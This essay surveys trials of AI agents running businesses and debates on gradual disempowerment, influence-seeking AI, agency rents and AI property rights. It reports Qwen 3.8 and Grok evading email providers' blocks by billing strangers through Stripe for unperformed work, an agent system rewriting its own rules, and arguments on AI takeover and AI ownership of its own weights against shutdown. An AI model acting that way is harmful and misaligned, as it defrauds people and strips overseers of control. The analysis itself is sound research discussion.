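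Opus 4.8 and Sol both built up large customer bases, then let them shrink to nothing before the end. That is sensible if only the cash on day 500 counts, but it would have left a real owner with a healthy bank balance and no business. This is a small example of how a measurable target can differ from what the person who set it wanted.

Other simulations have produced a similar spread of results. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models $200,000 each to run a start-up for a simulated year in which some clients were dishonest. Only three models consistently finished with more than they started with, and the best of them finished with $1.27 million on average.

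### Why simulated profits became real losses

The models in MMM-Bench were newer than those in CEO-Bench, so they are unlikely to have lost money because they were less capable than the simulated winners. Andon Labs has run both simulated and real-world tests. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500, but when the lab tested its successor with real people, it couldn't sell a single item.

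The short time frame explains part of the difference. When Chen and colleagues shortened their simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished below its starting balance, because a new company spends on its product and on advertising before it earns that money back from customers. Seventy-seven hours is far shorter than 50 days, and many sound businesses founded by people would also have lost money by then.

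Simulated customers are also easier to win than real ones. In CEO-Bench, advertising brings in prospective customers at a rate that depends on the channel, the company's reputation and the state of the economy. They subscribe if the product's quality, a single number, is high enough for its price. Spending on development tends to raise that number. The AI system doesn't have to think of a product that people want or persuade them to buy it from a new website.

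The CEO-Bench simulator also leaves out legal compliance, security and fundraising. Astra had trouble with terms of service and Neon invented birthdays because banks and websites expect a person to sign up, and CEO-Bench has no sign-up forms.

The two trials also count results differently, but this explains only part of the gap between them. Chen and colleagues rank each model by its best run, while Andon Labs publishes results for all fifteen businesses. If each bankruptcy counts as zero, Sol's average in CEO-Bench falls from $11.3 million to $3.8 million, which is still a large profit. The best of the fifteen real businesses lost $18. The software that connects a model to the simulated company also affects results. Fable 5 and Sol both did worse when Chen and colleagues ran them through their makers' own programming tools, so a company that buys a good model cannot assume that it will perform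 as well inside a different product.

### Invoices for work nobody ordered

MMM-Bench banned unsolicited sales messages, and trials without that rule suggest why it was needed. Bottleneck Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, first gave one model 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app (*GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*). The app went from 61 to 66 users and brought in no new revenue, and Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447.

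Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI models $300 each, an unlocked computer and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now" (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours, the models had sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. One was inactive for more than forty hours straight. They had spent $360 of their cash, plus about $2,800 on computing.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked computer code. It emailed unsolicited free reports to people who published code online, until email providers blocked its messages. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails invoices on behalf of businesses, and used Stripe to bill strangers for work Qwen had not done. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totaling $12,350. In its written reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action".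 xAI's Grok 4.5 got around its email limit the same way and billed people another $81.

Bottleneck Labs stopped the runs and cancelled every invoice, but only after recipients had begun to complain about spam. Until then, the only human check on the invoices was that each recipient could decline to pay. That check worked here, but in a company that pays hundreds of small bills a month, a clerk who approves by habit might well let a $49 invoice through.

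Qwen's operator asked for as much money as possible and mentioned no limits, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model had a goal its operator didn't share. But the email providers had set their own limit, and the model treated it as an obstacle to get around.

### Taking over a business that already has customers

In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it did not have to find its own customers. According to IntuitionLabs, it managed stock, prices and orders for several weeks, and at first lost money through discounts and other errors. Anthropic reports that it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, even though they made up nearly all its customers. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

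By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in companies' offices. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), AI agents made all the business decisions, including what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. When an agent needed someone to refill a machine, it could ask Andon Labs, which charged a fee.

An AI agent called Mona managed a café in Stockholm, including its employees. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona hired baristas, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it failed to order bread. About a month after opening, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting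 up. A member of Andon Labs' staff thought that Mona lost track of old orders once they no longer fitted into the text the model could process at once.

Andon Labs also runs a shop, Andon Market, whose AI manager publishes a blog. In *On Running a Real Business*, the AI manager writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day about prices, stock and staff schedules, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Language models can describe their own conduct wrongly, so this account is a poor source for how the shop works. If the account is accurate, the AI manager also decides which questions reach the Board.

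The most ambitious commercial attempt is by Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up that buys small online businesses and hands them to a network of AI agents called Steve-001. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reported that monthly revenue had risen 127.7% at one business and was 3% below its level at purchase at a second, while the third was too new to judge. Skyfall supplied these figures and has a product to promote. Revenue can also rise while a company loses money, and nobody knows how a human manager would have done with the same businesses.

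At Skyfall, a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. The agents have considerable freedom over other decisions, including how they work together. During a routine website update, two agents, one of which lacked the access to make the change, kept passing a task back and forth. The system eventually rewrote its own rules and added an agent to settle such disputes. A sensible manager would have done something similar, but would normally need permission to change who reports to whom.

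### Good at one task and poor at the next

The same system handled the permits well but forgot the bread. Figures from OpenAI, which uses AI agents heavily in its own research, help explain why. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of new models, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

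OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and presumably held back many they thought the agents couldn't do. The agents' success rate across *all* research tasks is therefore probably lower than 46%.

A 46% success rate can be useful or nearly useless, depending on whether anyone notices the failures. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, and nobody checks the work, all five succeed only 2% of the time. If a person recognises every failure and has the agent retry until it succeeds, each task takes 2.2 attempts on average and the project gets finished. Running a business is a long series of such tasks, and in MMM-Bench nobody checked them.

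According to an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, from September, people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

### Who proposes, decides and owns today

| Setting | Proposes | Decides | Owns the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trading | Software | Software, within preset limits | The firm or its clients |
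| Automated loans | Software | Software, under the lender's criteria | Lenders and investors |
| Hiring | Software draws up the shortlist | Software rejects most applicants, a person appoints | The employer |
| MMM-Bench | AI system | AI system | The people behind the trial |
| Skyfall's companies | AI system | AI system, except for the biggest decisions | Skyfall |
| Research at OpenAI | People and AI agents | People, on priorities and releases | OpenAI |

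Software may already make more economic decisions than people do, because trading and online pricing involve so many. Most of those decisions are small and follow rules that people wrote. People still make most of the large and unusual decisions, such as whether to build a factory or buy a company, although AI systems increasingly prepare the options. People or companies are responsible for the results in all these cases, and no AI system legally owns anything.

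The trials suggest that AI agents can now carry out nearly every step of running a small online business but do not yet reliably make a profit. This may change, since the models in CEO-Bench had successors within months. No human founders took part in MMM-Bench under the same rules, so its losses don't measure how far the models fall short of people.

Short trials are bad at revealing rare disasters. Fifteen businesses running for 77 hours each add up to 48 days of trading. If an AI manager had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of making a decision that ruined the company, the trial would have a 95% chance of showing no such decision. Over three years, the same manager would ruin about two in three of the companies it ran. Slow damage, such as a purchasing system's drift toward one supplier, could take months to show, so a trial of less than four days could miss that too.

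The trials also provide little evidence about sign-offs, because most left out the approver to test what the AI system could do alone. Companies like the pump maker usually keep one. Nobody knows how many of Qwen's fifty invoices a busy manager would have approved if each had come with a two-line justification.

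## Would competition move most economic decisions to AI systems?

Most of the AI managers tested so far lost money, and firms that keep losing money don't displace their competitors. The case for a large transfer of decisions concerns later systems that decide better than people, or equally well for less money. If such systems exist, Alchian's selection argument applies to every firm that still pays people to decide. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this case. In this account, firms hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, and people end up with little influence over the economy. The argument doesn't require any AI system to rebel or deceive anyone.

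### Why firms would hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why the economy serves people reasonably well today. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and by their figures about 60% of it has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People sometimes steer companies on purpose, through boycotts and strikes, but mostly they do it without thinking, by buying things and going to work. If companies stopped needing workers, the wages that fund this spending would stop too. Four pressures could lead companies to stop needing workers.

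Competition is the main reason firms might hand decisions to AI systems. Suppose the pump maker spends $20 million a year on materials, and its manager takes a day to approve each order. A competitor's software orders within seconds of a price drop and saves 2%. Keeping the manager's approval then costs the pump maker $400,000 a year, which is worthwhile only if she prevents at least that much in losses. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind and perhaps fail. For that to happen, the software must decide well enough that removing the person raises profits, and competitors must push prices so low that the firm can't absorb the difference. Both conditions have held for years in high-speed trading, but nobody has yet shown that they hold for running a whole company.

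AI systems are also easy to copy. A good human buyer takes years to train and can work in only one place at a time, but a company whose software negotiates well can run a hundred copies of it the same day. A small advantage in software therefore spreads much faster than a talented person's would. Mistakes spread just as fast. Copying also stays cheap only as long as chips and electricity do.

Weak regulation gives employers a reason to choose software even where it is no better than a person. An American employer pays 7.65% payroll tax on most wages, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000, and must also follow rules on minimum pay and workplace safety. It pays nothing comparable on software. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues called this a regulatory vacuum. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that makes the largest AI developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it does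 not affect the price of an AI purchasing system. This is the easiest of the four pressures for a government to remove, since it could tax AI use or lower the tax on wages.

The last pressure is falling investment in human skill. If the pump maker expects software to take over purchasing, it has little reason to hire trainees, and students have little reason to choose the field. Suppose it hires its last trainee in 2027, and a buyer needs ten years to learn to judge a complicated steel contract. By 2045 the youngest person in the company who can check the software's work is middle-aged and has no successor, and going back to human buyers would cost far more than keeping them would have. This can happen even if the software disappoints, because the expectation alone is enough to stop people from training.

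None of this has to feel like a loss while it is happening. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the first firms to adopt AI succeed, which encourages their competitors to follow.

### How fast could capital shift?

Suppose firms run by AI systems start with 5% of all business capital and reinvest everything they earn. Their capital grows by 8% a year, while that of firms run by people grows by 3%. The starting ratio is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, so the two groups are equal once the AI-run firms have grown 19 times as much as the others. That takes

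*t* = ln 19 / ln(1.08 / 1.03) ≈ 62 years.

The answer depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates:

| Growth of AI-run firms | Growth of human-run firms | Years until AI-run firms hold half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 19 |
| 8% | 3% | 62 |
| 5% | 3% | 153 |
| 4% | 3% | 305 |
| 3% | 3% | Never |

Reinvestment matters as much as skill here. If the owners of the AI-run firms took out five percentage points of the return each year to spend, those firms would grow at 3% and their share would stay at 5%. If both groups earned 8% and only the owners of the human-run firms spent five points of it, the AI-run firms would make no better decisions but would still reach a half share after 62 years.

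The gap in growth rates also has to last. If the AI-run firms grew at 20% a year for ten years and everyone else then matched that rate, their share would stop rising at about 20%. And they must keep finding things worth investing in, which gets harder as they grow, since nineteen years at 20% would multiply their capital more than thirtyfold.

The shift might be faster than the example suggests, because the example assumes that firms never move between the two groups. The pump maker can switch from human-run to AI-run by changing its software and its approval rules. If thousands of firms did that, AI systems could be running half of all capital within a few years, whatever the growth rates. These figures don't measure who owns the capital.

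### Richer but less influential

In the 62-year example, human-run firms become more than six times as large while their share falls from 95% to 50%. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss *relative disempowerment*. People keep their wealth, or even become much richer, but they play a smaller part in economic decisions. They might live on dividends, government payments or a basic income. Measured growth would be very high, but more and more of the activity would be things like building computing centres for purposes that no person cares about.

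People disagree about how bad this would be. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions could look like utopia, with benevolent AI systems running a society of happy people. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose.

*Absolute disempowerment* means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy's measured output is high. AI-run firms might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If data centres were willing to pay ten times the present price for electricity, a household's monthly bill would rise from $150 to $1,500. Suppliers might also stop making things for people whose spending no longer matters much to them. Anything that needs only thinking could stay cheap, so someone might have an excellent free tutor but be unable to afford a flat.

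Relative disempowerment does not necessarily lead to absolute disempowerment. People who own half of a much larger stock of capital can pay higher electricity bills. They become poor only if the price of necessities rises faster than their income, which is most likely for those who own nothing and have lost their wages. The dispute is therefore largely about who receives the income from capital.

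### What the labour share measures

The share of US gross domestic income that goes to employees' pay and benefits has already fallen by several percentage points since around 1970, to about half. Gross domestic income is everything earned from production, including wages, profits, rent and interest.

The 60% labour share that Kulveit and colleagues cite includes part of what self-employed people earn as well as employees' pay. The lower figure here covers only employees, so the ten-point difference doesn't show that labour's share has fallen.

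The labour share also measures who gets paid, which can change without any change in who decides. If the pump maker buys welding machines and lays off its welders, wages fall and profits rise, but the same managers run the company. Conversely, the purchasing manager could keep her full salary for years while software chose every supplier and she clicked "approve", and the labour share would not move. High profits in a few industries or a rise in rents can also lower the labour share without any AI. A falling labour share does matter for the argument about income, because people who earn less from work depend more on what they own or what the state pays them. Evidence that decisions have moved to AI systems would have to come from records of who proposes and who decides.

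### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about where competitive pressures could lead. Technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities trade mainly with one another because they negotiate faster than anyone else. They eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous pensions.

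Goods are plentiful and cheap, and for a long time people are delighted. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and courts can't find a harm to punish while prices keep falling. Even board members no longer know whether their companies serve people or only placate them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

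Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators that adapt. In the last version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries either loosen their own rules or fall behind. Each version ends the same way. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, who arrive even if one of them wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If so, correcting or shutting down one AI system would achieve little while the competitive pressure remained.

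Readers of the post objected that its story does require AI systems with divergent goals. They argued that a company whose AI chief executive was loyal to its shareholders could produce as much as any other company and still ask the shareholders what to do with the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, loyal systems would work as hard to secure it as to build factories.

Critch answered that loyalty can weaken gradually. At first, the board and its AI chief executive meet often. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system warns that it will serve the board less well, but the board insists because competing boards have done the same. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but none can risk slowing down alone.

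This is a plausible account of how boards lose control of daily business even when every AI system is loyal, and it resembles the way Lio's customers raise their spending limits. It explains extinction less well, because an economy that rich could keep everyone alive with a tiny part of its output, and a loyal system would do so without needing a board to decide. Poor coordination is therefore enough to move decisions to AI systems, but disaster would also require systems whose goals differ from their owners', or violent competition between groups of owners.

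### People as owners

The most common objection is that people would still be in charge, because an AI system is legally somebody's property and so are its earnings. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander considered this in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an earlier version of the production web. He imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software. Eventually the company is owned by an algorithm-run fund and sells only to other automated firms. But he reasoned that people had to invest in the first company, so all the companies should belong to people in the end, however many of them own one another.

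This is a strong reply to the concern about absolute disempowerment, at least for people who own assets. Many people own very little. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest 10% of American households have in recent years owned roughly 90% of the shares held by households. Everyone else would need wages or a government willing to redistribute.

Ownership protects people's income better than their control over decisions. Shareholders of large companies already receive the profits while making few of the decisions, and a retired teacher whose pension fund owns part of an AI-run steelworks would have no say in what it makes. 80,000 Hours imagines a board that overrules its AI systems, and its share price then collapses because the systems had the better strategy. The board keeps its formal authority, but each such episode makes it less likely to use that authority.

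Still, owners don't need to understand the steel business to make the choice that matters most in the growth example. If they told the AI systems to pay out five percentage points a year as dividends, and the systems obeyed, the AI-run firms would gain no share.

### People as customers

Firms also need customers, but Alexander tried to imagine an economy without human ones. A mining company buys robots and produces steel, while a robot company buys steel and produces mining robots. The two could in theory expand forever by selling to each other. He doubted this would happen because the first companies have to serve people, the next ones serve those companies, and nobody would pay to set up a pointless loop. But he thought one could form by accident if each of a hundred layers of suppliers wanted something slightly different from what the layer below it wanted.

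*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) argues that robots need iron ore to multiply, so if people own the mines, the robots can't multiply without their consent. That is right as long as the owners decide whom to sell to. But if they have told their software to take the highest offer, a robot company that outbids other buyers can get its ore without anyone consciously approving the sale, even though the owners are paid.

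Customers can influence firms only by spending money, and most of them earn it by working. If they lost their wages, household spending would depend on dividends and government payments, and firms would serve whoever still had money to spend. Firms could easily ignore a boycott by people with a twentieth of all purchasing power. So the power of customers can't by itself prevent disempowerment, because it disappears along with their incomes.

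### People as voters and lawmakers

Parliaments can tax AI systems, forbid them to make certain decisions, or require a person's approval. They would keep some of this power even if countries competed to loosen their rules. A government that can't control where pumps are made can still tax or ban pumps sold on its territory, as countries already do through value-added tax and product safety rules. Competition limits such measures most when a country depends on exports or fears falling behind a military rival.

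Kulveit and colleagues' deeper worry is that governments might stop listening to their citizens. States have had to consider their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits and had automated its police would need them much less. As a rough comparison, several governments that live on oil revenue answer to their people very little, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norway's example suggests that institutions can survive such revenue if they are strong before it arrives. However, Norway still needed its people to do nearly all other work, so its example may not hold for a state that automates that work too.

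80,000 Hours mentions a more hopeful possibility, that capable AI systems would help people solve these problems, including how to agree to slow down. For this to work, the systems would have to advise people honestly, sometimes against the interests of the companies that deploy them.

### Slow adoption and work for people

New technology usually takes longer to spread than its inventors expect. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and took about another two decades to reach half. Owners had to rebuild their factories around the motors. The pump maker would similarly have to reorganise its records, contracts and job descriptions before software could run its purchasing. Slow adoption delays the transfer more than it changes the outcome, though it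 gives lawmakers time to act. But software doesn't require new buildings, and companies may cut back on training people long before they finish adopting it.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why buyers might refuse AI services indefinitely. In the model, two traders each divide their spending between their own production and the other's. Money that a trader spends on itself stays with it, and money spent on the other comes back only if the other buys something in return. If both spend everything on each other, each holds half the money in the long run. If one trader bought nothing from the other while the other kept buying, it would end up with all the money. Buying is therefore worthwhile only if the other's products are at least twice as useful per dollar as the trader's own.

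The result could apply to a country that fears sending its money abroad and never getting it back, but it applies poorly to single firms. The pump maker's human buyer doesn't spend his wages on pumps, so the company has no reason to demand that software be twice as good. Prices in the model also don't adjust, and Cai and colleagues don't test the model on any actual market.

People may also want some services from other people. Parents might prefer a human teacher, and few would pay to watch robots play football. As automation makes other goods cheaper, households could spend more on these services, raising wages there. Kulveit and colleagues include a simulation in which wages grow at first and collapse only shortly before full automation. But tastes can change, and they point out that some people already have AI romantic partners or describe AI models as close friends. These jobs also wouldn't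 give people influence over other economic decisions, such as which factories get built.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people could find work even if AI systems were better at everything. Suppose an AI system can use an hour of computing either to earn $500 designing chips or to inspect ten pumps, while a person can inspect one pump an hour. The AI system is ten times faster, but its operator gives up $50 of chip design work for each pump it inspects. The operator therefore gains by hiring a person to inspect pumps for less than $50 an hour.

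This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it holds only while computing is scarce. If the operator can buy another hour of computing for $5, inspection by AI costs 50 cents a pump, and nobody would pay the person more than that. The principle guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but not that the wage will buy food. Salib and Goldstein accept that the principle could fail if AI systems ran short of something people need to live, such as energy.

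### Can an AI system hold property?

Almost every reply so far relies on people owning the AI systems and their earnings. No legal system lets software own things in its own name, but some company forms come close. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2015 that someone could set up an LLC, write into its founding agreement that it must do whatever a certain program decides, and then leave. The company would keep owning property and signing contracts with no people in it. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this. Wyoming and Tennessee have moved towards allowing it by recognising organisations governed through an algorithm, a form invented for cryptocurrency projects.

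*How to Count AIs* proposes a more controlled form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, and it could own property, make contracts and be sued, but its owners would have to be people named on a public register. A secret digital key would authorise its actions. An AI manager could issue limited versions of the key, such as one that allows reading the network settings and another that allows spending up to $100. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could check what a given version allowed. If the A-corp caused damage, a court could seize its assets, and its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested.

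The proposal relies on selection to keep A-corps pursuing consistent goals. An A-corp that gave its key to copies with other aims would lose its money and computing power and go out of business. The proposal predicts that the surviving companies' goals would match those of the AI systems at the top, which may differ from the owner's. An owner who noticed a mismatch could withdraw the money and close the company, or let the systems spend some of the money on their own aims as a kind of salary.

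A fair criticism of A-corps is that they would speed up gradual disempowerment by making it easier for AI systems to run more of the economy. *How to Count AIs* replies that the gains from automation will go somewhere anyway, probably to a few technology companies, and that A-corps are at least visible and taxable. People could vote to limit their size or keep them out of critical industries. This reply depends on governments doing what voters want, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive as AI systems produce more of their revenue.

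### Should AI systems have economic rights?

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, go further and would let advanced AI systems themselves make contracts, own property and sue for damage, in order to protect humans. They start from a game in which people and a capable AI system have different goals, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

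If the two sides can trade under contracts that courts enforce, each exchange brings each side only 3, but they can repeat it. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. An AI system that can't own anything has no prospect of these gains, because its owner can take whatever it earns or switch it off.

The calculation leaves out impatience. If the value each side places on an exchange falls by more than 0.06% from one exchange to the next, all future exchanges together are worth less than 5,000, and no number of them is enough. That limit is about 20% a year with daily exchanges and about 3% with weekly ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including impatience would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, which is true only below that limit. The payoffs are only illustrations, so the exact rates mean little. But an AI system that expected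 its operator to replace it within months would have little patience, regardless of the law.

Rights also let an AI system accumulate wealth, and it might do so until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously and would make the rights conditional, so that a system lost them if it used its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They also argue that without rights such a system would fight anyway, so rights at worst postpone the conflict. That follows only if fighting is the likely alternative and the system is neither weak enough to control nor strong enough to win easily.

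In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, the two also argue that AI rights would help the economy grow. Serfs and slaves had little reason to work hard or invent anything, and the two cite research that found the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18%. They argue that AI systems with goals of their own would likewise have more reason to work well if they could keep some of what they earned. In their view, faster growth would eventually leave people better off even if AI systems took half of everything.

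"Eventually" could be a long time. If AI rights raised growth from 4% to 5% a year, people with half of the larger economy would need about 72 years to have as much as they would have had without those rights. This calculation also assumes that the AI systems' share never rises above half. Systems that saved more than people did would keep gaining share, as the AI-run firms do in the growth example, but here the AI systems would own the capital. Windfall Trust's essay proposes taxing and redistributing large fortunes, whoever holds them. It is also unclear whether AI systems need rewards to work hard.

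*Against Coercion* (2026) goes furthest, proposing that an AI system have inalienable ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. An operator could then no longer switch off a bad purchasing system and keep the machines it ran on. Present law still allows operators to do this, and AI-run firms can hold a great deal of capital without any AI system owning any of it.

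## Could AI systems with divergent goals gain economic power?

An AI system can run a large part of a company without gaining anything for itself. If the pump maker's software chooses every supplier and the company keeps the savings, the software has authority over purchasing but nothing to spend on other aims. To gain economic power, a system with divergent goals would have to obtain resources that its operator never meant it to have, such as money or computing time, and keep them long enough to use them. Economists and AI researchers disagree about both steps.

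### Measurable targets and hidden aims

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, started much of this argument. The first of its two parts is about measurable targets. Trial and error can make a system very good at anything people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but it is much less useful for teaching a system to help that voter work out which candidate would bring about the society she wants. Similarly, a system can learn to reduce reported crimes without preventing any, or to increase someone's wealth on paper without giving them more control over real resources.

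Suppose the pump maker scores its purchasing system on the discounts it obtains. One supplier lists a housing at $100 and sells it for $70, while another charges $65. The system scores better by buying the first, so the company pays $5 more than necessary for each housing. A manager who notices can change how the system is scored. Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while, until the economy became too complicated for people to follow and the repairs depended on trial and error against some other measurable target. Investors would still own shares in profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking that their money was having the effect they wanted.

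This part is close to gradual disempowerment, and it could happen without any AI system seeking power. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has objected that societies have increasingly relied on measurable proxies since the industrial revolution, and life has kept getting better. Christiano would have to answer that people could still understand and correct those proxies, which may not remain true.

The second part of Christiano's account is about systems that seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own ends would also score well, because doing so would get it deployed. Christiano worried that many different goals would lead to this behaviour, while the goal a developer intends is a narrow target. He was reassured that training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right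 goal before it was capable of such a strategy. Still, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

At first, AI systems with divergent goals would be useful and well behaved, because that is how they would gain influence. The danger would come once people depended on automation so heavily that they could not recover if much of it failed at once. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures. Or, without any visible disaster, a general might give an order and find that nothing happened. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees. People could not take the work back, because almost everyone doing it would be opposed.

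### A twelve-year-old on the throne

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear doesn't fit what economists know about agents. An agent can earn an agency rent when the principal can't see everything it knows and does. Economists have found many things that make such relationships harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the resulting rents are usually modest.

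Hanson imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs a steward to manage the kingdom. The child may not do worse by choosing a more capable steward. If a mediocre steward produces $100 million a year and pockets a tenth of it, the child gets $90 million. If a brilliant one produces $200 million and pockets the same share, the child gets $180 million, even though the steward takes twice as much. The brilliant steward would have to take more than 55% to leave the child worse off than the mediocre one would.

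The example is persuasive about income, but a steward's salary and pilfering don't measure the risk of a capable regent taking the throne, which has also happened to kings. Hanson accepted that AI systems might save their income and eventually control most capital. He treated this as a separate and familiar concern, and argued that anyone who expected disaster from agency problems had to show why AI differed so much from the cases economists had studied.

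### Can ordinary rents add up to power?

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered Hanson in 2020 after asking Christiano what he had meant. Christiano did not think his account implied unusually high rents. On their reading, AI systems collect ordinary rents, and the main harm comes later, from what the systems do with the money. The brilliant steward takes only $20 million a year. If he invests it at 5% while the child spends everything, he will have about $1.3 billion after thirty years, more than seven times the child's yearly income. Economic models of agency would count the $20 million a year as his rent, but they would not cover what happened if he spent the $1.3 billion on an army.

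Carlier and Davidson therefore found that research on principals and agents neither supports nor refutes Christiano's worry. They also doubted how much of it applies to AI. After a long search that included asking specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts, and the results of one model often fail to hold in a slightly different one. Hanson responded that critics can say this about any theory in any field. That is a fair complaint about vague scepticism, but the shortage of models with a weaker principal is a specific gap, and Christiano's worry is about that case.

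A harder problem for the accumulation story is that an AI system may have no way to save what it earns. Unlike the steward, who has a bank account, a purchasing system that stops running when the order goes out has nowhere to keep anything, and its earnings belong to the company. Carlier and Davidson noted that computing time could replace wages in the models, and that some systems could not carry rents forward because people switch them off after each use. A system that runs for months, manages a budget and can rent computers is better placed to accumulate something, even if all of it legally belongs to the operator.

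### Would competition remove the rents?

The computer scientist Wei Dai questioned whether imperfect monitoring produces rents at all. Suppose a human buyer can accept $10,000 a year in gifts from suppliers without anyone noticing. If plenty of people could do the job, applicants would accept a salary $10,000 lower to get it, and the person hired would earn no rent because they would be no better off than in other work. Carlier and Davidson partly accepted the point. They changed their claim that AI agents *will* get some rents to a claim that they *could*, and argued that only something close to perfect competition would eliminate those rents.

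Even then, the company can lose, because the low-paid buyer still favours suppliers who give him gifts. The pump maker saves on his wages but pays more for its housings. Jensen and Meckling called this the residual loss, and competition for the job doesn't reduce it. Competition also can't always push pay down. When dismissal is the only punishment, a job must pay better than the alternatives for the threat of losing it to matter, and an applicant who accepts lower pay has less to lose if dismissed.

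With AI systems, competition takes place mainly between developers. If three of them sell similar purchasing software, licence fees fall and the pump maker benefits. The lower fees reduce the developers' income without taking anything from the software itself. If each system spends a tenth of its computing time on something the pump maker didn't ask for, competition reduces that waste only if the pump maker can see it and at least one of the three systems wastes less. Copying makes competition fiercer because hiring a thousand more agents costs little, but if they are all copies with the same fault, the pump maker can't avoid it by choosing a different copy.

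### How prices can discourage diversion

Prices may restrain AI agents even when nobody can see what they are doing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models an economy in which every company gives an AI agent some computing capacity, *A*. The agent diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without producing the software the owner wanted, and uses the rest for the company's work. The owner knows the agent's goal but can't enforce how it uses the capacity, and hires workers only after the agent has chosen *b*.

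The agent chooses *b*, between zero and *A*, to make this as large as possible:

*J* = *m* × profit(*A* − *b*) + *ψ* ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

The first term is the company's expected profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work. The second is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. The number *ψ* sets the weight of that reward, and *b*₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops adding to it. The factor *m* is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, allowing for the chance of a disaster that hits every company.

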